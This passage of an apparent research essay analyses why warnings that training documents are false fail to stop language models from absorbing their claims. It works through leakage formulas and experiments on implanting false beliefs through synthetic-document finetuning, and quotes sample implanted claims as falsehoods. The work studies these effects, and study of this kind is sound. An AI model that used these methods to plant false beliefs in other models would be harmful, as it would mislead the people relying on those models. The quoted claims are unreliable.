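They then consider a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among random filler words and give the matching answer. They prove that it can answer every question if it has enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights. The number needed is again roughly proportional to the number of facts. The fact that either kind of weight can be enough fits a suggestion by Hase and colleagues that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so.

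Storing one answer for "Roman concrete" after the marker and another without it takes about as much capacity as storing one extra fact. A model with 70 billion parameters has enough capacity to keep the two answers separate. The filler words change from text to text, so a network that reacts to them makes errors, and training makes it ignore them. If the same marker opens every text about a claim and there are no contrast documents, training doesn't push the network either to ignore the marker or to rely on it.

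### How one update spreads

Since location matters less than overlap, the useful quantity is how far a training step on one text moves the answer to another. Let F be a framed text up to the point where the claim A appears, and U an unframed question. Write g_F for the gradient of log p(A | F) with respect to the weights θ, and g_U for the gradient of log p(A | U). Training on the framed text changes the weights by η g_F. For a small change in the weights,

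change in log p(A | U) ≈ (change in θ) · g_U = η g_F · g_U.

The claim becomes more likely in text without the marker if the two gradients point in similar directions, less likely if they point in opposing directions, and stays equally likely if they are at right angles. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) derives the formula in the same way and notes that the neglected terms are of order η², negligible when the steps are small.

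The effect of the same step on the framed text is η g_F · g_F, so the share that leaks is

leakage of one step ≈ (g_F · g_U) / (g_F · g_F).

If a step raises log p(A | F) by 0.10 and the ratio is 0.8, log p(A | U) rises by 0.08. A claim's probability without the marker would then rise from 1% to 1.08%. This change is small, but finetuning takes thousands of steps.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a fuller version that splits the effect into three factors:

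Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η 𝒜(x′) 𝒦(x′, x) 𝒢(x, y).

Here x is the training text and x′ is the test prompt. The factor 𝒢 measures the model's remaining error on x, 𝒦 measures how much the two inputs depend on the same weights, and 𝒜 converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. Training on framed text may fail to change the answer to a question for two separate reasons. The text and the question may have little in common (𝒦 is small), or the model may already predict the claim so well that it has little left to learn (𝒢 is small). Only the first would show that the network keeps framed and unframed answers separate.

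*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, to first order, a training step on one input affects a second input as much as a step on the second affects the first. Training on a contrast document that makes the claim less likely without the marker therefore also tends to make it less likely with the marker, and training on the next framed text makes the claim more likely again. The two kinds of text partly cancel each other's effects until the network learns to distinguish them.

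It is less certain how well a formula for one small step describes a whole finetuning run, because the gradients change as the weights do. However, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* cites earlier evidence that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable while a language model is finetuned. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested a related approximation that treats the gradients as fixed throughout. Across 14 language tasks, it often held when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes much earlier work for only assuming that a finetuned model stays close to its starting point. That assumption is safer for a few dozen examples than for the 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues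 used, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its final size.

### The leakage ratio in a linear memory

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) explains that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training inputs. Given a new input, the layer retrieves what it learned from each training input in proportion to the inner product between the two. In such a layer, how much an update from marked text affects the output on unmarked text therefore depends entirely on the overlap between their inputs.

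Let the orthogonal unit vectors s and m represent the parts of the key that come from the subject and the marker. An unframed question about Roman concrete has the key s. The same subject after the marker has the key s + a·m, where a is the marker's strength relative to the subject's. The memory holds a weight vector w, and its score for the claim is w · key. The score represents how much training has raised the log-odds of the claim over the correct answer.

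If the memory trains on framed texts alone, every step adds some multiple of s + a·m to w. After any number of steps, then, w = c(s + a·m) for some c. The score with the marker is c(1 + a²), and without the marker it is c, so

leakage = 1 / (1 + a²).

The table gives three cases. The third column uses an example in which the claim starts at log-odds of −4 (a probability of about 2%) with or without the marker, and training raises it to +4 (98%) with the marker.

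| Marker strength a | Leakage | Probability of the claim without the marker | Weight on m needed to separate the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 97% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.33 |

When the marker is weak, the memory produces the claim almost as readily without the marker as with it. More training on framed texts doesn't fix this, because it raises the claim's log-odds in both cases. With a leakage of 0.5, raising the framed log-odds to +8 would raise the unframed log-odds from 0 to 2, and the probability from 50% to 88%. A high belief rate after long training therefore doesn't show that the marker had no effect on what the network stored, because the marker may have halved the strength of the claim without preventing the model from stating it.

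Contrast documents change the solution. Suppose the target score is 0 for contrast documents, which lack the marker, and 1 for framed texts, which have it. Then w · s must be 0, so the whole score has to come from the marker, and the weight on m must be 1/a (the last column of the table). The model can separate the two answers however weak the marker is, but a weaker marker needs a larger weight, and training builds that weight more slowly because each framed text moves the weight on m by an amount proportional to a.

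This example uses squared error as the loss to keep the arithmetic simple. With equal numbers of framed and unframed texts and a = 0.3, the memory learns in two phases. In the first, it reaches nearly the same score with the marker (about 0.52) as without it (about 0.50). In the second, these scores move towards 1 and 0 respectively, but about 46 times more slowly than in the first. For small a, the length of the second phase grows as 1/a². If only one text in 101 is a contrast document, as in the earlier toy corpus, the second phase takes about 27 times longer.

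Models can also be slow to use informative cues other than frames. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified attention model passes through a stage in training when its answer depends only on the relation, even though the input also includes the subject. At that stage, if asked for a country's capital, the model would spread its guesses over all the capitals it has seen.

### How much of its context a subject's state carries

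In terms of this memory, premise 2 is that *a* is small. If the state at "Roman concrete" were the same regardless of the preceding text, *a* would be zero and the claim would leak completely into unframed contexts. In their work on editing facts, Meng and colleagues found that the state at a subject's last token depends on the preceding text, so they averaged the subject's key over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.

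*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that, for one difficult group of facts, edits made using keys with preceding text failed on prompts that began directly with the question, because keys without preceding text were too different. Adding a random opening to those prompts raised the success rate to between 91% and 100% in three models. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original ROME code mixed the two kinds of key in one formula, which ruined models after repeated edits. Using either kind consistently solved the problem.

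Slocum and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to implant their false claims with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method that also uses the state at the subject's last token as its key. They observe that this state carries information about the whole sentence up to that point. When they put a lot of context before the subject, the edit tied the new claim to the context rather than to the subject. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which an edit works when a question is asked on its own but fails when distracting text precedes it.

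Those edits use a special formula to change selected weights. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, tested ordinary next-token training, which is closer to the case at issue. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on short passages containing several made-up facts, such as that the Polish activist Marek Edelman worked in London, and then asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in its passage, the worse the models recalled it, with scores falling by up to 56% by one measure. When they put the text that had preceded the fact back in front of the question, after checking that it did not contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The models had stored the facts, but in a form that depended on the preceding text.

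They also prove a result for a simple transformer that closely resembles the linear memory. One relevant token and one context token receive almost all the attention, and the context token receives δ times as much as the relevant one. After one training step, the score for the new answer is η with the context token and η/√(1 + δ²) without it. The leakage is 1/√(1 + δ²) here, rather than 1/(1 + δ²), because the model rescales the combined vector to a fixed length. At δ = 1, 71% of the score remains without the context token.

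In their setting, the model still gives the old answer when the context token is absent. If η is 0.8, the new answer scores 0.8 with the context token and the old one scores 0.5. Without the context token, the new answer drops to 0.57 and the old one rises to 0.71, because the relevant token alone brings out its old associations at full strength. Most of a claim's strength can therefore leak outside the frame without changing the model's answer, and after long training the model may state the claim despite a strong marker.

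These results are evidence against any version of premise 2 in which the weights store facts independently of context. They do not show that a warning has much effect on how a fact is stored. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the preceding text was on the same subject as the fact, and all of it was missing from the question, whereas a one-line warning is only a small part of a document's context.

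The number and variety of the documents should matter too. In the linear memory, suppose that each of n framed documents adds its own incidental context of strength b to the key, at right angles to everything else. The leakage becomes

n / (n(1 + a²) + b²).

With no marker (a = 0) and b = 3, one document gives a leakage of 0.1, but a hundred give 0.92. What the memory learns about the subject accumulates across documents, while what it learns about each incidental context matters less and less because those contexts differ. A marker that all the documents share does not average out, so with many documents the leakage approaches 1/(1 + a²) again. This could explain why facts from a single passage stay tied to their context, while a model repeats claims from thousands of varied documents in answer to almost any question about them. It also suggests that a warning in the same words every time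 should leave a stronger trace than warnings that share little wording or meaning.

The evidence for this averaging is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that training on several paraphrases of each passage did not reduce the dependence on context, perhaps because the paraphrases kept the same content. Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents constant and found that more varied documents greatly improved a model's use of a claim in indirect tasks but made little difference to its answers to direct questions.

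Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy that weakens this dependence. They add a term to the loss that pushes the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the whole preceding text. With this term, recall fell by 22.9% from the first facts in a passage to the last, instead of by 41.8%. But when a passage has a warning at the top, the last few tokens would rarely include it, so the method should make the model more likely to learn the passage's claims without the warning.

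### Where a transformer differs from the linear memory

The linear memory treats the marker's strength, a, as fixed. In a transformer, attention determines how much of the marker reaches the subject's state, and training changes attention too. Training on contrast documents could therefore increase a as well as the weight on the marker. Once a starts to increase, the answers should separate faster than the 1/a² estimate implies.

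Feed-forward layers are also nonlinear. ReLU gives a key a threshold, so a partial match can produce no response. Suppose a key has weights s + a·m, with a = 1, and a threshold of 1.5. The framed state matches it with a strength of 2 and gets a response of 0.5. The unframed state matches with a strength of 1 and gets no response, although the linear memory would leak half of the claim. In general, any threshold between 1 and 1 + a² blocks the unframed question but not the framed one. That range is wide for a strong marker, but for a = 0.3 it runs only from 1 to 1.09. Such thresholds make context-gated recall possible, in which the surrounding text selects which stored answer comes out, as when a question names a year. But by premise 1, the framed texts alone do not require the network to learn such a threshold.

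In the linear memory, an unframed question differs from a framed document only in lacking the marker. A real question is also shorter, comes in a chat format and uses different wording. Any of these can lower recall, as chat prompting did for Saka's models. To measure the marker's effect, researchers therefore need a second model trained on the same documents without it. If the model trained with the marker states the claim 30% of the time and the one trained without it does so 32% of the time, the marker had almost no effect.

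## What happens when training documents are labelled false

Slocum and colleagues trained models on the same kind of document with and without a warning that the contents were false. They used the same model and number of documents as in their main experiments. Their 24 claims fell into four plausibility classes, with nine claims in the egregious class and five in each of the others. The egregious claims include that honeybees break the sound barrier, that New Zealand has a third main island, and that arithmetic gives different results in different places.

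### Short, long and conspicuous disclaimers

The generic disclaimer was one sentence at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models "believe something false". A reader could not tell from this which statement to reject, because a document about Roman concrete may also contain many true ones. The claim-specific disclaimer therefore added a summary of the false story and identified which parts were false.

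Both disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, so vagueness doesn't explain why the generic disclaimer failed. But the longer disclaimer has a drawback, because it repeats the claim to deny it and so links the subject to the claim one more time in each document.

The researchers also tried to make the warning harder to miss. One version called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", but it worked no better on claims outside the egregious class. Training on synthetic chats instead of documents did not help much either. The loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, and the warning came at the start of either the user's message or the reply. It worked slightly better in the user's message, but again only against egregious claims. Only an instruction in the training chats to pretend that the claims were true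 kept all of them out of ordinary answers.

These results are compatible with premise 1 but don't test it, because every document about a claim carried the warning. They give more support to premise 3, because the model gave the implanted answer even though the test questions lacked the warning and looked nothing like the training documents. A model trained on unlabelled English documents also repeated their claims when the researchers asked about them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

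The results for premise 2 are mixed. If the stored link contained no trace of the marker, and the marker had no other effect on learning, the warning should have made no difference to any claim, but it did make a difference to the egregious ones. The warning may have become part of the key that triggers the claim. Or it may have made a bizarre claim less surprising during training, which leaves a smaller error to correct and so changes the weights less. To distinguish these explanations, one could measure how much training raises the claim's log-odds when the warning precedes it and when it doesn't. Similar rises would suggest that the model simply learned less, while a much larger rise after the warning would suggest that the warning had become part of the key.

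### Recognising a false document and learning from it

Training on documents without a warning changed Llama's beliefs even though the original model could identify many of them as artificial. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to rate how machine-generated these documents looked, it gave high ratings for most claims, often nearly as high as for documents with the warning.

The finetuned models rated documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the more plausible claims, including one about a Kansas vote on abortion, they rated those documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A developer using a model to screen a corpus for false documents should therefore choose one that hasn't yet been trained on that corpus.

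In one test, the researchers first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning, then used that method to implant the false claims as usual. The earlier training did not weaken the model's belief in the claims either.

The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. The team rewrote the documents in three versions, in which the people and institutions were well known and respected, believable but invented, or absent. All three implanted the claims about equally well. A fourth version replaced technical language with lay terms, which lowered belief on some tests. The largest drop came on a test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false states of affairs and chooses the more likely one. Those descriptions are highly technical, and the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the drop may not be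 due to a loss of authority.

Making the documents consistent helped much more than making them realistic. The researchers started with poor documents, some of which still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and got large improvements by removing contradictions with the false story and stating its claims more directly. One would expect consistency to help in the linear memory if documents that agree add to the same link and documents that contradict each other partly cancel out.

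Models can take a source's credibility into account when the prompt names the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and attributed each table to a different source. Eleven of the models preferred a government agency or a newspaper over a private individual or a social media user. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference.

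The contrast suggests that training on a document does not use everything the model can work out when it reads one in its prompt. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Schuster and colleagues gave the models two conflicting answers, so a preference for one source could decide between them. In the finetuning experiment, tens of thousands of documents all agreed. If repetition can outweigh credibility within one prompt, it could easily do so over a whole training run.

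### Mentioning a claim and believing it

The tag at the top of the synthetic documents had a clearer effect than the warnings, but it mainly changed how often the model raised a subject. One implanted claim was that an advisory committee to the US drug regulator, the FDA, had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. To measure unprompted mentions, the researchers asked the model to help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, explain how the FDA assesses drugs for rare neurological diseases, and suggest what to consider in a health policy career. They counted any answer that mentioned the drug or the vote, even if it was inaccurate.

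Mixing in web pages made the model bring up its implanted subject less often, and adding the tag reduced this further but did not eliminate it. Neither change greatly reduced the model's belief as measured by direct questions.

Another test shows that frequent mention is not a sign of belief. The researchers told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information, or on true information, and asked them to guess what it was. Models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases. They had acquired a tendency to mention Relyvrio, which is separate from any belief about whether the vote was unanimous.

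A model has to predict a document's subject and then the claims about that subject, the same split as in the medical-textbook experiment. Tagged documents nearly always discuss Relyvrio and untagged web pages almost never do, so a model lowers its loss by predicting the subject only after the tag. The web pages act as contrast documents for the subject but not for the claim, because hardly any of them describe the committee's vote. Nothing in the loss therefore pushes the model to make the claim itself depend on the tag.

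As premise 1 predicts, a marker controls behaviour where the training data contain a contrast and has little effect where they don't. When the researchers kept the tag but removed the web pages, mentions became more frequent again. This is better evidence for the premise than the disclaimers are, because the researchers changed the amount of contrast and the model's behaviour changed with it.

Distance from the tag could also partly explain why it affected mention more than belief. A document's subject is usually clear within a few words of the tag, while the false claim may come hundreds of words later.

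Including the tag in the loss, so that the model also learned to predict it, lowered belief on some tests. The three premises don't obviously explain why learning to predict a fixed tag should weaken belief in a claim about a drug. The tag, like a web address, also gives no reason to doubt what follows, so its failure to control belief is weaker evidence about frames than the failure of the disclaimers.

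### Why plausibility matters

A warning that the documents were false worked against an inverse cube law of gravity but not against methane-absorbing concrete. This is odd if the model stores claims regardless of such warnings, but it had probably already learned a great deal about gravity. Training on the false gravity documents then had to overcome much stronger evidence for the correct law.

A hypothetical example shows how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that, when the question contains no warning, unlabelled documents raise a claim's log-odds by 8 and labelled documents raise them by 6, so the label removes a quarter of the effect for every claim. The two claims differ only in their starting log-odds, which are −2 for the plausible claim and −7 for the egregious one.

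| Claim | Probability before training | After unlabelled documents | After labelled documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 12% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Egregious | 0.1% | 73% | 27% |

The label makes almost no visible difference to the plausible claim but reverses the answer on the egregious one. This contrast can arise even if the label works the same way on both claims. With half as much training, the plausible claim would reach 88% without the label and 73% with it, so the label's effect should be easier to see in a shorter run. Since 10,000 documents were enough to implant the plausible claims, a test with 40,000 could easily miss a moderate effect. An effect would be even harder to detect for events after the model's training data ended, because the original model already tended to favour the false version.

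Other results from the same experiments support this reading. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted how well implantation worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). The model's ratings of the claims' plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

Egregious claims were also more sensitive to changes unrelated to warnings. The researchers reduced the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. Belief in one egregious claim, about a comment that programmers supposedly use to make reviewers skip code, fell from 80% to 50%. Belief in the more plausible claims fell little. Egregious claims seem to be close to the point where a model changes its answer, so almost anything that weakens the training noticeably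 reduces belief in them.

Another possible explanation is that the label is stronger for egregious claims. A warning of falsehood makes an absurd statement much less surprising, so it improves prediction more for these claims, and training may give it a larger part in the key. Shorter training runs could help distinguish the two explanations. If the label reduces the log-odds that training adds by the same proportion for both kinds of claim, the starting point is enough to explain the results. If the proportion is much larger for egregious claims, the label's strength must differ too.

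A model may also retain knowledge that contradicts its finetuning, even after it stops expressing that knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave wrong answers to open questions, but still assigned higher probability to the right answers on multiple-choice questions.

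They then used two kinds of training data to implant false outcomes of news events. They generated the first kind by instructing a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the second by giving the model a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed these prompts before finetuning, so nothing in either dataset marked the outcome as false. Models trained on either kind stated the false outcome, but probing showed that belief in the true outcome generally survived better after training on the first kind. A warning could similarly leave more of the old knowledge in place without changing the model's answers.

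Sometimes a model reverts to its old knowledge when it reasons. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that gave an implanted answer when they replied immediately but dropped it when they reasoned first. While reasoning, they recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and returned to what they had originally learned. Many of the implanted facts were as implausible as Swedish being the official language of Japan.

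Slocum and colleagues saw such reversals in at most about 10% of cases with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. When the model's answer did change, it usually moved from false to true on egregious claims and from true to false on more plausible ones. We would also expect this pattern if the outcome depends on how much contrary knowledge the model has.

A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, reports results that seem to count against this. It used probes to estimate the beliefs of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters before and after they trained on false claims. Among statements related to those claims, beliefs that started near 0 or 1, indicating strong confidence, moved more than those that started near 0.5.

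But a belief can rise a lot and still end up low, so the size of the shift and the final level need to be measured separately. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's estimate for false baking instructions rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while its estimate for a claim that mathematics varies by location rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The claim with the lowest starting point also finished lowest in the smaller model. This is weak evidence on whether the starting point affects the final level, because only three claims were implanted and the mathematics claim had twice as many documents as the baking one.

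### From labelled falsehoods to fiction

Slocum and colleagues got the disclaimer results using LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to them. The correction's rank, 64 in their experiments, limits how many independent directions it can have. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain why the warnings failed, because even a rank-1 correction implanted claims strongly after ten passes through the documents. It is less clear whether training all the weights from the start would lead to the same solution.

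The exposure was also extreme, with about 20 million tokens on a single claim and hardly any of the corrections that a hoax on the web may attract. In the disclaimer experiments, each model learned one claim at a time, so the warning always appeared with the same subject. A model trained on many subjects, some with warnings and some without, would have more chance to learn what a warning implies. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained one model on documents about many claims, but its aim was to make the model accept claims in its prompt.

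These labels explicitly mark a document as false, which a novel's title page does not do, so a model that ignores the labels might still respond to the conventions of fiction.

Despite its name, the FictionalQA dataset cannot show whether a model discounts documents labelled as false or fictional. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in the form of news reports, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. The prompt for the events told GPT-4o to avoid science fiction and the word "fictional", and the prompt for the documents asked for close imitations of real ones. The paper describes no label on the finished texts, so a model that repeats the events has not ignored any signal that they are invented.

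The dataset still shows how easily a test can overstate what a model has learned. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on documents about two-thirds of the events, mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary web text. The model's accuracy on four-option questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. Its accuracy on questions about the other third, events it had not been trained on, rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%.

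The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement came from something other than knowledge of particular events. The model may have learned what kinds of names and answers such documents contain. Some wrong options were also easy to rule out, and one, "Western and Eastern", appeared in almost a third of the questions. An experiment that labelled such documents as fiction and then tested recall would also need control questions about events that no training document describes.

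The researchers also trained models on the structured outlines from which GPT-4o had written the documents. The models learned to predict these outlines almost perfectly, yet their answers to questions improved less than after any other kind of training. Like Saka's recall figures, this complicates premise 3. However, the training set contained only about 66 outlines, and the models saw each one many times. The lack of variety may have kept the facts tied to their original context, as we would expect from the linear memory when a claim is learned from few documents.

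## How context can select which stored fact is recalled

The answers to some questions depend on context. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so either club can correctly complete "Ronaldo played for". A model that names the right club for each year can't be relying on a link from "Ronaldo" to one club regardless of the year. Dated facts are therefore the strongest evidence against premise 2 as a general statement about how networks store claims. It is less clear whether a warning or a title page can select which fact is recalled, as a year can.

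### Two routes from the year to the answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how four open-weight models recall dated facts: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Every question had the form "In [year], [subject] [relation]", as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and followed five completed examples with other years, subjects and relations. The facts came from TempLAMA, a dataset covering 2010 to 2020. The researchers kept a subject and relation only if the correct answer changed over that period and the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different correct answers.

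They first used attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from reading the year. They applied it to nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers lowered it most. Blocking the last token of the prompt lowered it from the middle layers onward, and blocking the words of the relation had little effect. The year therefore affects recall at the same two places where a frame marker could act in the three-stage account.

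To find out how the year in a prompt changes the model's internal state at the subject, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. They ran the same prompt with two different years, such as 2010 and 2020, and copied the state at the last token of the subject's name from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. This raised the score of the 2010 answer, lowered the score of the 2020 answer, and barely changed the scores of answers that were right in other years. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

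Niwa and colleagues tested whether the year simply adds the same "2010" component to every subject's state, as the marker does in the linear memory. They estimated this component by averaging how other subjects' states differed between 2010 and 2020, then added it to the 2020 state and blocked every other way of reading the year. The generic component closed at most 10% of the gap between the two runs, while the true 2010 state closed 24% to 38%, depending on the model. The generic component therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of the effect, and for none of it in the DeepSeek model.

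Most of the year's effect on the state therefore depends on the subject, and the linear memory cannot represent that dependence. The name and the year may still start out as a simple sum. Several feed-forward layers have processed them together by the middle layers, and a layer with thresholds can turn a sum into something specific to the pair. The experiment shows that the name and the year have interacted by then, but it doesn't show what the earliest keys look like.

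The model still has to extract the answer from this state. Each layer has several attention heads, which read from earlier tokens in different patterns, and the relation affects which heads read the subject. Niwa and colleagues picked the 10% of heads whose reading of the subject depended most on the relation, and removed what those heads read from the subject. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% when they did the same to similar heads picked at random.

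On the direct route, information passes from the year straight to the last token. The researchers isolated how this information differs between 2010 and 2020 and added the difference to the 2020 run, which closed 37% to 49% of the gap. When they froze the feed-forward layers at the last token, the same change closed at most 1%. The signal from the year barely favours either answer when it arrives, and feed-forward layers in the upper part of the network turn it into a preference. A search for traces of a frame only in the subject's state could therefore miss a marker that acts by this route.

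The two routes work in parallel. When the researchers let information about the year reach only the subject, only the last token, or both, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the joint gain in three models and within 7% in the fourth. Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect. The subject route contributed 64% to 75% for questions about offices that people held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

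### Attention heads and competing answers

In the earlier paper *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied a different competition, between an answer in the prompt and one in the weights. They gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Over 62,992 such prompts, Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised capital 43% of the time. Models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data. Larger models also gave it more often, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

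Yu and colleagues then found a single attention head that pushed the model towards the memorised capital. Multiplying the head's contribution by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 86.2% and cut memorised answers to 4%. However, the head turned out to promote geographical words, and on a broader set of facts the same change made both kinds of answer rarer, so the head does not seem to be a general switch between using the prompt and using memory.

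The competition also differs from the one between two dated facts, because the model can copy "London" from the prompt, while a year only helps it select among answers it must already have stored. A warning that a text is false is like the year, since it usually doesn't state the correct alternative.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones, such as the number of sides of a triangle. They found one or two in each of three models and switched them off. The table gives the average probability of the right answer before and after.

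| Model | Dated facts | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The largest drop, in Phi-3-mini, comes almost entirely from one of seven categories, national defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. The average over the other six fell only from 29.1% to 28.4%. These heads seem to be specific to time, but without them the models kept most of their ability to recall dated facts. This is consistent with Niwa and colleagues' finding that the year also reaches the answer by other paths.

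The heads in Llama-2 also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt said "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004". A network can therefore pick up the same condition from different wordings, as it would have to do with frame markers, which vary even more than dates. Park and colleagues also took one head's output from prompts the model had answered correctly and added it to a prompt it had answered incorrectly. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president in the year in question, so the model had already stored the right answer but had not selected it.

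### What training makes such recall possible

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied how transformers learn to use context to select which stored fact to recall. They trained small transformers on artificial texts about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. Each text listed attributes of one subject, and filler tokens before each attribute indicated its type, just as "is in" can signal that a country will follow. They then tested the models with prompts that replaced the filler with examples, as in "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the correct continuation is "Greece".

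The models learned the facts well enough to complete texts in the original format, but scored close to zero on the test. After the researchers finetuned them on lists like those in the test, using only half of the subjects, the models could also complete lists for the other half. Finetuning also worked when the lists still contained a few filler tokens, too few to identify the type of attribute reliably. The researchers' explanation is that the original training stores the facts and finetuning adds a new way to reach them. They prove that in a simplified one-layer model, under certain assumptions, one or two steps of gradient descent can be enough to do this without changing the weights that link subjects to their attributes.

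The near-zero score is only weak evidence against premise 3. The models couldn't recall facts they had stored once the filler was missing, but the filler had indicated which attribute to give. An unframed question about Roman concrete still specifies what is being asked, so the failure gives little reason to think that a model would be unable to answer it with a claim learned under a warning.

The success after finetuning is more relevant because the models learned to use a cue with some subjects and then used it with others. If frame markers work the same way, a model might not need contrast documents about every subject. It could learn what a marker implies from subjects that appear both with and without it, then apply this to a subject that has appeared only with it. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the context selected among different attributes of a subject and never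 between conflicting answers to one question.

### Why years are a favourable case

Niwa and colleagues chose facts for which the model's answer already depended on the year. This makes sense for a study of mechanism, because a model that gives the same club for every year has no year-dependent recall to trace. They also left out smaller models, which answered too few of the facts that change over time correctly. Their results therefore show that a transformer can make recall depend on context, but not how often it does so by default.

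Other tests suggest that even dates often fail to select the right fact. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Struggle to Achieve a Consistent Temporal Representation of Facts*, built TimeStress, a dataset of 521,000 statements that pair 2,003 popular facts with right and wrong dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on it and found that the best one perfectly separated right dates from wrong ones for only 11% of the facts. This standard is strict, because a single mistake fails a fact, and the paper describes the errors as rare. But the facts were popular, so they had presumably appeared many times in the models' training data.

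Training data also includes many documents that show how facts differ from year to year. Match reports, biographies and league tables place Ronaldo at different clubs in different years, so a model that ignored the dates would predict many of them badly. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues had almost no documents that provided a similar contrast for the warnings.

The position of the context also matters. In Niwa and colleagues' prompts, the year comes a few tokens before the subject and the answer, whereas a heading may come hundreds of tokens before the claim, and a retraction comes after it.

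Finally, a year helps identify the right answer, while a warning only rules one out. To respond well to "this is false", a model needs another stored answer. It has one for gravity and probably for Roman concrete, but not for an invented event. The best response is then "I don't know", which a mechanism for choosing between stored answers doesn't provide.

### What a prompt with no year retrieves

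When a prompt contains no year, neither route has any information about the year to pass on. The mechanism that Niwa and colleagues describe explains how a model answers a question that gives a year. A question that doesn't mention fiction or falsehood corresponds to one that gives no year, so the mechanism doesn't explain how a model answers it.

The linear memory suggests what to expect. Let the score be the log-odds of Real Madrid over Juventus, and let m₁ and m₂ be the parts of the key that come from 2010 and 2020, at right angles to each other and to the subject s. Texts from 2010 have the key s + a·m₁ and a target score of +1, and texts from 2020 have the key s + a·m₂ and a target of −1. Training that starts from zero and fits both targets ends at

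w = (m₁ − m₂)/a, so w · s = 0.

A question without a year therefore gets a score of zero, which favours neither club, even though every training text has a year. In the earlier example, where all the texts had the same marker, the score without the marker was 1/(1 + a²) of the score with it. Two opposing markers can thus have the same effect as contrast documents. A "this is false" heading rarely has such an opposite, because accurate documents don't usually open with "this is true".

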